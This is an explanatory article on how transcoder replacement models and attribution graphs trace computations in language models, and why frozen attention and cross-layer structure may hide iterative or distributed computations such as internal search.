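# What transcoder replacement models miss when a computation is iterative or spread out

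## How a replacement model turns one prompt into a graph

A transcoder replacement model is a copy of a language model in which sparse, readable units replace the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that are hardest to analyze in detail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this copy to draw the computation behind one output as a graph. The nodes represent things like "the word *digital*" or "about to write an acronym", and the edges show how strongly one node influenced another. The best-known version comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), which applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

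For a single prompt, the method reproduces the model's output exactly, but it needs several simplifications. The graph can still represent some computations well. But if a network repeats one operation through many layers, or divides a task among many positions, the graph could show a shorter and simpler computation than the one that happened, or none at all. Search, in which a system generates options and picks one, may well involve both, and some alignment researchers very much want to find it.

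### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

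*Circuit Tracing* builds on the description of this stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers wrote, so a layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative.

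Because the residual stream is a plain sum, every layer can read directly what any earlier layer wrote. If an early layer writes through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads through $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ gives the later layer's response to what the early one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because the model doesn't store them. The edges of an attribution graph are virtual weights between units smaller than a layer.

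An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Interpreting the neurons one by one mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

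Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the attention pattern $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The formula combines two separate mechanisms, the QK circuit $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit $W_O W_V$, which determines what it carries over from there. When a model is about to spell out an acronym, for example, the QK circuit determines whether a head at the last position attends back to "Digital", and the OV circuit determines whether the head brings back the initial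 letter, the meaning or something else.

The only nonlinear operations here are the MLPs, the softmax that produces the attention pattern, and normalisation, which divides the stream by a number computed from the stream itself before a layer reads it. Everything else is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, which people know how to decompose. The replacement model removes the nonlinear operations, or at least confines them to places where they don't interfere with the analysis.

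### The transcoder

A replacement model uses transcoders in place of the MLPs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) introduced their use for tracing circuits through MLP layers, and defined a transcoder as a wider, sparsely active MLP that approximates a densely active MLP layer. A transcoder takes the same input as the original MLP and is trained to reproduce its output. It has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active on any given token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. The language model stays fixed while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens.

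A transcoder provides a readable substitute for a step of the model's computation, which is necessary for drawing a circuit diagram. The older sparse autoencoder takes the model's activations at one point and reconstructs them, so its output describes the model's state in readable form but not how the model computes the next one.

Those are per-layer transcoders: a feature at layer 5 helps to reconstruct the output of the layer 5 MLP and no other. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the kind that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. The encoder is

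$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. The number before thresholding is the feature's preactivation. The decoder then reconstructs the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ as

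$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the reconstruction at layer 10 draws on the features of layers 1 to 10, and each of these layers has its own decoder matrix for layer 10. All these matrices are trained together, which takes a lot of compute. A CLT has the same number of encoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with equally many features, but roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters, where L is the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for a two-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and that training one with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800.

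Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures how badly the reconstruction misses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2.$$

The second penalises activity:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. Since tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, the penalty is close to a count of active features, and it barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger. Multiplying by the decoder norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its decoder to compensate. In the largest runs, an average of 88 out of 10 million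 features were active per token for the 18-layer model, and 235 out of 30 million for Haiku.

Neither loss term measures whether the CLT follows the same steps as the original network. Together they reward the CLT for predicting each MLP's output with few active features, so if an early feature can predict a late output directly, nothing in training forces the CLT to reproduce the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not guarantee that the CLT had learned the same mechanism.

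### Running freely, or pinned to one prompt

Researchers can build two rather different things from a CLT. The first, the replacement model proper, is a network that runs by itself. As *Circuit Tracing* describes it, the model computes the CLT features of layer $\ell$ when the computation reaches the input of that layer's MLP. When the computation reaches the MLP's output, the model overwrites that output with the summed contributions of the features in layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. Attention runs as usual and recomputes its patterns from the current contents of the residual stream.

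When run this way, the replacement model diverges from the original. A small reconstruction error in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, where the CLT receives activations unlike those it was trained on, and the errors compound. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy tokens from this test by keeping only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of such tokens can't explain what the original did on a particular prompt.

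Researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. Like the full replacement model, it substitutes CLT features for the MLPs, but with two corrections. It takes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt and holds them constant. It also adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an independent replication, likewise distinguishes the full model, which replaces the MLP outputs with reconstructions, from the local one, which preserves the original outputs by adding the reconstruction error back in.

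With these corrections, the local model's activations and logits equal the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are the right ones, because adding back whatever was missing would make any transcoder match, even a terrible one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away.

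The real test of a replacement model is to disturb it and the original model in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after a disturbance, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies compounded considerably over further layers. An iterative computation, with many steps in sequence, depends on these long-range effects, which the local model predicts worst.

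### Why freezing makes the interactions linear

In the original network, one feature's contribution to another has no single value, because it depends on how much the first feature's activation changes and on everything else in the context that competes for the same attention. Suppose a feature on the token "Digital" has activation 5, and a head at the last position gives "Digital" 0.8 of its attention. The head carries 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of whatever its OV circuit extracts. Doubling the activation to 10 with the attention pattern frozen doubles this to 0.8 × 10 = 8 units. Without freezing, the stronger feature may also draw more attention, say 0.9, and the head then carries 0.9 × 10 = 9 units.

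Freezing removes that second effect. With constant $\alpha_{ij}$, the head's output is a weighted sum of fixed matrices applied to the stream, which is linear. With constant denominators, normalisation is multiplication by a fixed number. The CLT features replace the MLPs, and each active feature adds its activation times its decoder vectors to the stream. The path from one feature to another is therefore linear unless it passes through a third feature, and those routes count as separate edges. Each feature still applies its own threshold, so its *preactivation*, rather than its activation, depends linearly on earlier features. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show why attention went where it did.

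### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node stands for a CLT feature active at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens gets three nodes. Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten, and in the cases they studied fewer than three were usually enough. Error nodes carry the part of each MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

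The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's activation on this prompt times the virtual weight between the two. Written out, the virtual weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^T J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The source feature $s$ writes its decoder vectors at each layer from its own up to the one before $t$, and the target feature $t$ responds to the direction given by its encoder vector. $J$ connects the two by summing over all the paths that information could take from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by that head's OV matrix and by the frozen attention weight. When both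 features are at the same position and no path goes through a head, the expression reduces to the inner product of the target's encoder vector and the sum of the source's decoder vectors.

A single edge therefore sums the contributions of every attention head that carries information between two features, and of the source feature's outputs at every layer it writes to. If twelve heads each carry a twelfth of some piece of information from one position to another, the graph shows the same single arrow as it would if one head carried all of it.

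Since everything between features is linear, the contributions to a target add up exactly:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the preactivation of $t$ and the sum runs over all the nodes with an edge into it, error nodes included. A small example with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge into the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
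| Second feature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 1.5 |
| **Preactivation** | | | **4.0** |

If the target's threshold is below 4.0, it fires with activation 4.0. The two features account for 2.5 of that, and a researcher can trace what activated them. The remaining 1.5, or 37.5% of the input, comes from the error node and can't be traced any further. With a threshold of 3.0, the target would not have fired without the error term.

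The untraceable share also tends to grow as one follows the graph backwards. Say the first feature gets a quarter of its own input from another error node. Then 0.5 of its 2.0 units lead nowhere either, and half of the target's input is now without a known source. (Shares like these make sense only while all the edges are positive. Features can also inhibit each other, and when Ameisen and colleagues compute influence through the graph they take absolute values first and scale the inputs of each node to sum to one.)

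In the introductory example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completed the prompt *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its initial in the right place, and these feed "say DAG" features, which raise the output. Direct edges from the word features to the output represent information that attention heads carried over without involving any further MLP features. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention.

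They then checked the graph by intervening in the original model, setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. They kept the attention patterns fixed during these interventions too, so the check could not detect effects that run through attention patterns.

Even for a short prompt, a raw graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it heavily before reading it. Each graph explains the output at a single token position, so following a model through a sentence requires building one graph per token and joining them by hand. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs for models that already have transcoders. It also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

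### What would count as search

Search is a computation that produces candidates, evaluates them, and selects one based on the evaluation. Route-finding programs such as A* do this, and so does Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes such algorithms in much the same way and adds that they use the evaluations to refine the set of candidates as they go. Its counterexample is an image classifier, which narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer. Few people would call that search, which also requires representing and comparing alternatives.

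The candidates can be constraints or partial solutions as well as complete answers. A chess player may search over threats that any good plan has to deal with, and a traveller planning a long trip can choose the flight first. A network might represent such candidates in some compressed internal code, and a researcher who looks only for complete answers could overlook them.

Search is iterative when it repeats the same operation over layers or over tokens. Iteration over layers is awkward for a transformer because its layers don't share weights and information only flows upwards. *Searching for Search* points out that a network that needs an evaluation function five times in a single prediction must therefore learn it separately in five places. The number of layers also limits the number of sequential steps. In an attribution graph, such a loop would show up, if at all, as several sets of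 different features at different depths, and a reader would have to notice that they do the same job. Iteration over tokens is easier for the model because each token it writes becomes input to the next run of the same weights, but the loop then extends over several graphs.

Search is distributed when positions or heads share the work, and it can be iterative at the same time. The candidates might be at one token position, their evaluations at another, and the selection at a third. Or a dozen heads might each do a small part of the comparison, so that no head alone looks like it is comparing anything. Ameisen and colleagues call this possibility attention superposition, and warn that studying the QK circuits of individual heads could then be misleading.

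Transformers may also do no real searching and rely instead on a large collection of heuristics, a possibility that *Searching for Search* explicitly allows for. Failing to find a search would not settle whether they search, because, as the post notes, an experiment meant to test whether a network proposes candidates only tests whether it proposes them in a format that the chosen method can detect.

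Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have a specific reason to care. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a capable model ends up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends, and that training gives it a general-purpose search process which takes its goal as an input. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would find both and make the concept the goal of the search. Setting the goal directly would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. Wentworth granted that someone still has to choose the right goal, that either assumption could fail, and that the strategy did not seem robust enough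 to try on a superintelligence. A commenter under the post thought the search assumption was probably false for the systems that matter. Search takes far more computation than heuristics, so a model might compare ten plans, or a million, but do most of the work in generating them, and changing the goal used in the final comparison wouldn't necessarily help. Someone replied that a search process can generate its own heuristics by dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version, and that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Which of them is right depends on what trained networks contain.

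## A multiple-choice question: the graph does not say why attention moved

One test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". This is induction, which means predicting B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. Even a network with two attention layers and no MLPs can do it. A head in the first layer copies "Aunt" to the position of the next token, "Sally". A head in the second layer then attends from the final "Aunt" to the position holding that copy, and copies "Sally" from there.

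The March 2025 attribution graph for this prompt leaves all of that out. Ameisen and colleagues found direct edges from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit, but the graph doesn't show how those edges came about. From the graph, we can tell that Haiku wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why it chose "Sally" over "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier. Older methods had explained the attention step in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backward here.

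For induction, a reader can fill in the missing step from earlier research, but that doesn't work when nobody knows how the model makes its choice. The second example asks in what year World War II ended, offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and stops just before the letter of the answer. Haiku answers "B". The main input in the graph is a feature that fires on the tokens following "(b)". There is also a direct path from the token "B" and a contribution from "say B" features. A model that always picked the second option could produce much the same graph.

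Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They conjectured that Haiku first copies "B" onto the "1945" token, where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A head at the final position then attends to that token because of that feature and retrieves the "B". Another possible explanation for the direct path is that the model tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses the tag to attend straight to the letter. They could not tell from the graph which explanation was right. They report many other prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

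### A selection step without an edge

A small example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. One attention head at the final position has to divide its attention between two options. It gives the tokens of option B a score of 3 and those of option C a score of 1. The softmax turns these into weights:

$$\alpha_B = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = 0.88, \qquad \alpha_C = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = 0.12.$$

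Suppose B's whole score comes from a "correct answer" feature on its tokens. Removing the feature lowers B's score to 0 and leaves C's at 1.

| | Score of B | Score of C | Weight on B | Weight on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original run | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Feature removed, original model | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Feature removed, frozen graph | – | – | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If each option's tokens carry one unit of that option's letter, the head delivers 0.88 units of "B" and 0.12 of "C" before the removal. Afterwards it delivers 0.27 and 0.73, so it now delivers more "C" than "B". The frozen graph predicts no change in the attention weights because it never recomputes them.

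The "correct answer" feature may still have an outgoing edge in the graph, but that edge measures what the head's OV circuit copied from the feature. If the OV circuit copies only letters, the edge has a weight of zero, and pruning may well delete the node. The graph would then omit the feature that determined the answer.

In terms of search, the three years are candidates, the "correct answer" feature records the result of an evaluation, and the softmax makes the selection. The graph has no edge for a selection made by attention. It does show the content that arrived from the selected position, but that content would look the same if the head always attended there regardless of the evaluation.

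### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair. It uses the fact that the attention score is simple before it goes through the softmax. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, a head's score for a query position and a key position is

$$s = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

The query position is the one attending, and the key position is the one it may attend to. The formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. So if each vector is a sum, we can multiply the sums out like two brackets in algebra.

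A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream provides those sums. It writes each vector as active features plus a constant bias $b$ and a leftover error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature activations and the $v$'s are the directions in which the features write. Multiplying out gives

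$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \left(v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon.$$

Each term is a QK attribution, the contribution of one thing on the query side combined with one thing on the key side. Together they add up exactly to the score. The score of 3 for option B might break down like this (again with invented numbers):

| Query side | Key side | Contribution |
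| --- | --- | --- |
| "Multiple-choice answer comes next" | "Correct answer" | 2.0 |
| Bias | "Correct answer" | 1.0 |
| Other features | Other features | 0.4 |
| Any | Error | −0.4 |
| **Score** | | **3.0** |

The two rows with "correct answer" on the key side account for all three points, so the table shows which feature drew the head to option B, which the frozen graph could not show. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same kind of expansion and separates each pair's activations from the factor $v_i^T W_{QK} v_j$ (scaled by the size of the head). That factor depends only on the model's weights, so it describes what a head tends to match regardless of the prompt.

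If a hundred features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions, and there are many position pairs and many heads. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key vectors according to their tokens' positions. The score then depends partly on position information that isn't in the residual stream, so the formula has to be extended to cover it.

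### Finding the heads behind an edge

An explanation of one head's attention is useful only if that head did something that mattered to the output. Edges in the original graphs don't record this, because each one adds up every route through every head. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, the share of an edge that each head carried. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later at position $p_t$, the attention part of the edge is

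$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t).$$

The sum runs over the heads of a single layer, and $O_hV_h$ is the OV circuit of head $h$. A head's loading is its term in the sum. It is large when the head both attends strongly from the target's position to the source's position and has an OV circuit that maps the source feature to a vector aligned with the target.

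The formula works only for neighbouring layers. In a transcoder graph, two features can be many layers apart, and information can pass through a head at one layer, stay in the residual stream for the next three, and then pass through another head. With 12 heads per layer, information can take 13 routes through each layer (any of the heads, or none), so there are about 138 billion paths through ten layers, even before counting the positions they could pass through. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Cross-layer transcoders don't help with this. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might pick out the important paths, but they left that for later.

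They avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can run through a chain of heads. They tried three ways to do this. One was to train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. Another used multitoken transcoders, a sparse substitute for attention layers that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had developed in *Progress on Attention*. Each feature of a multitoken transcoder has an encoder at the position where information starts and a decoder at the position where it ends up. A learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns moves the feature's activation between the two positions. One feature can therefore represent information that several heads move together.

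In both of these, reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, with edges between adjacent layers. This loses the linearity of the original method, because the MLP between two sets of features is still nonlinear. The attributions are gradients that may hold only very close to this one prompt, or may make no sense to a reader.

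So the repair partly moves the gap from attention to the MLPs. The new graphs can explain attention, which the old ones could not, but their edges through the MLPs are weaker than the exact linear edges the old graphs had through the (replaced) MLPs. Tracing a search that alternated between comparing options in attention and processing them in MLPs would require both an account of attention and strong edges through the MLPs.

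### Aunt Sally and World War II again

For the induction prompt, Kamath and colleagues started from the "Sally" output and the "say Sally" features on the second "Aunt". A small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to that output and those features. According to the QK attributions, these heads combine two heuristics: they attend to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

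To test this, they scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only in the input to the chosen heads' QK circuits, leaving the features unchanged for the rest of the model. When they removed the features from that input, induction disappeared and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts. The frozen graph could not have predicted this result, because the intervention acts only on where the heads attend.

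They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They guess that when one head stops attending, a head in a later layer starts to attend in its place. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many, which supports the guess. Such backup heads would make a search shared among heads harder to find. A backup head may do nothing visible on the original run, so no graph of that run will include it, and switching off a head that does make the selection can leave the output unchanged.

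For the other half of induction, the model records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". Many edges connect the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. These heads attend because "first name" features on the query side match "title preceding name" features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues ignored positional information throughout, though it should matter when several people with titles appear and the model has to find the most recent one.

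Real attention scores also involve more than one matching pair. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" matches itself. These two matches contribute to the score independently, with only weak cross terms between them. Even two matches is a drastic simplification, and a generic preference for names also adds to the score.

For the World War II question, head loadings again picked out a fairly small group of heads. QK attributions showed that these heads always favor correct answers, because of a query-side bias, and favor them more when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then intervened on the key side. They suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, and in further runs also injected them into option A or option C, tracking how the answer changed. They say the results validate the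 mechanism that the March paper had only conjectured.

That explains the selection, at least for this prompt, but the evaluation is less clear. The repaired graph suggests that the "correct answer" features come from two groups of features, one on "1945" (in the context of the end of the war) and one on the words of the question. But error nodes hide the inputs that arrive from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model compares the date with the question.

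### When attention does the evaluating

In another of their examples, attention seems to carry out the evaluation too. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the expected process, in which the model recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the prompt.

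Tracing back from the "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from the "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from "banana" features and fairly generic noun features. These inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite verdicts. The heads that carried them did differ. One set, called concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and the other, called discordance heads, does so when they don't.

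The QK attributions support this. A "yellow" feature on the query side and a "banana" feature on the key side raise the concordance heads' attention score and lower the discordance heads'. The signs are reversed for "red" and "banana". In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues changed only the query input of these heads, suppressing one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer flipped to "No".

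The same heads seem to check sums. For 18+5=23, they respond to "numbers separated by an interval of 5" at one position and "5" at the other. Again, there is no clear sign that the model adds the numbers first. Flipping an answer from "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Perhaps several concordance heads each check something different and must all find a match, while one discordance head is enough to reject.

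A frozen graph of these prompts would show noun features feeding a verdict, with hardly any difference in the sources between the true statement and the false one, because the comparison happens in the QK circuits. This is a fairly strong reason to expect that a search's evaluation step, as well as its selection step, could happen in attention, where the graph would miss it, since attention scores are well suited to checking whether two things match. In these examples, though, the model only checks a single candidate supplied by the prompt and doesn't produce any of its own.

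### Does a "correct answer" feature explain multiple choice in general?

The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that a token can only receive information from tokens before it. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right option while reading them, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Even putting the question first isn't always enough. If the task is to pick the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors, whether the first option is correct depends on the second.

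The post also reports an experiment on Llama 3 models, using three combinations of model and task in which the model scored above 90% whether the question came before or after the options. One was the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on a set of easy science questions, which scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with it last. For each order, the experimenter listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The lists were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. Since the "correct answer" mechanism can't work with the options first, the post concludes that these models mainly use some other mechanism for both orders.

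The theoretical argument is right, and it limits what we can infer from the World War II prompt, where the question came first. The experiment is weaker, because ranking heads by direct effect shows which heads delivered the answer but not what made them attend where they did. The same head could match "correct answer" features when the options come last and something else when they come first. The post acknowledges that the two circuits might share heads in this way, and that it tested only one family of models.

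Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present some evidence in *HeadVis* that heads can be this flexible. HeadVis is a tool for studying one attention head across a large body of text instead of one prompt. When they used it on the answer-selection head from Haiku, none of the examples that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified a text's sentiment, and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. But the features that did the matching did not overlap between cases, and the query feature for multiple choice never activated together with the key feature for sentiment. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behavior with many instances, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test.

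### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain an attention score, but the model uses attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the options. In the worked example, B had a score of 3 and C a score of 1. If a feature on option C raises its score to 4, the weights become 0.27 for B and 0.73 for C, just as they did when B lost its "correct answer" feature. But B's score is still 3 and its breakdown into pairs hasn't changed, so someone who reads only B's attributions won't see why B lost attention.

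Kamath and colleagues have the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so for now someone has to look for them by hand. Nine months later, Luger and colleagues still reported that they could not see any logic that depends on competition among keys, because they had studied one query and one key at a time. They point out that a head could carry out the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A's keys higher than B's. On a prompt where A is present, B's lower score would look like a minor detail.

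A case study by Luger and colleagues shows how indirect the reason for an attention score can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at "a". The later head responds to a country that doesn't fit its surroundings. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The later head attended to "a" because of the features the earlier head had written there, which a reader could not guess from the attention patterns alone.

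*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that accounts for competition between positions and works on the original model, without transcoders. It starts from one head attending from one position to another, and splits what every earlier component wrote into the directions that the head's QK circuit reads. It then estimates how much each piece affects the attention weight after the softmax, with all the competing positions included. It removes the most influential pieces one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the causes of that attention, and the method repeats the procedure on the heads that wrote them.

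Franco and colleagues tested it on three short tasks. One is indirect object identification, in which a model continues *Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to* with "Alice". The previous version of the method used scores before the softmax, and its average trace for Gemma-2 2B on this task had 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. The new version reduced that to 87 nodes and 215 edges, which is a good argument for including the competition. However, the pieces are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of them passed a statistical test for having a usable short description, and in Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. Each node is also a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, so the method loses the detail that transcoder features provide inside the MLPs.

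Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, also work without a replacement model. They pass credit for an output backwards through the network and record whether each step ran through a head's queries, keys or values. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, their method recovered the three known connections between heads and identified the correct type of route for each. It measures an earlier component's effect on attention by how unevenly the component changes the scores across positions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The basic version treats the query as fixed, so it traces which components made a position's key match the query, but not which ones produced the query. Other versions follow all three routes.

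*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the QK circuit into small, readable parts. The method isolates the covariance between queries and keys that comes from matching on one particular property, then extracts the few directions responsible for it. In language models, it found directions for semantic categories and for binding, which tags items that belong together. Binding was the rival explanation for the World War II prompt, so a method like this might help to tell the two explanations apart.

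### Whether one head is the right unit

All of these methods explain the attention of individual heads or sum over heads, so attention superposition could still make them fail. Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of it in an 18-layer model. They trained some multitoken transcoders in which each feature could use several heads, and others in which each feature was tied to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features looked worse, often linking unrelated tokens. An autoencoder trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately, which suggests that some attention features also span layers.

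This is decent statistical evidence, but it includes no worked-out case. In 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behavior that emerges only from several heads and is hard to see in any one of them. Nobody yet knows whether these tools would detect a search spread across heads, or what it would look like in them.

Multitoken transcoders also can't show why attention moved, because they take the original model's attention patterns as given. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, with each pair reading one direction on the query side and one on the key side. They couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added. They came to suspect that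 some attention behavior depends on many directions at once, and Luger and colleagues suspect the same of the answer-selection head.

### What the tools of 2026 do

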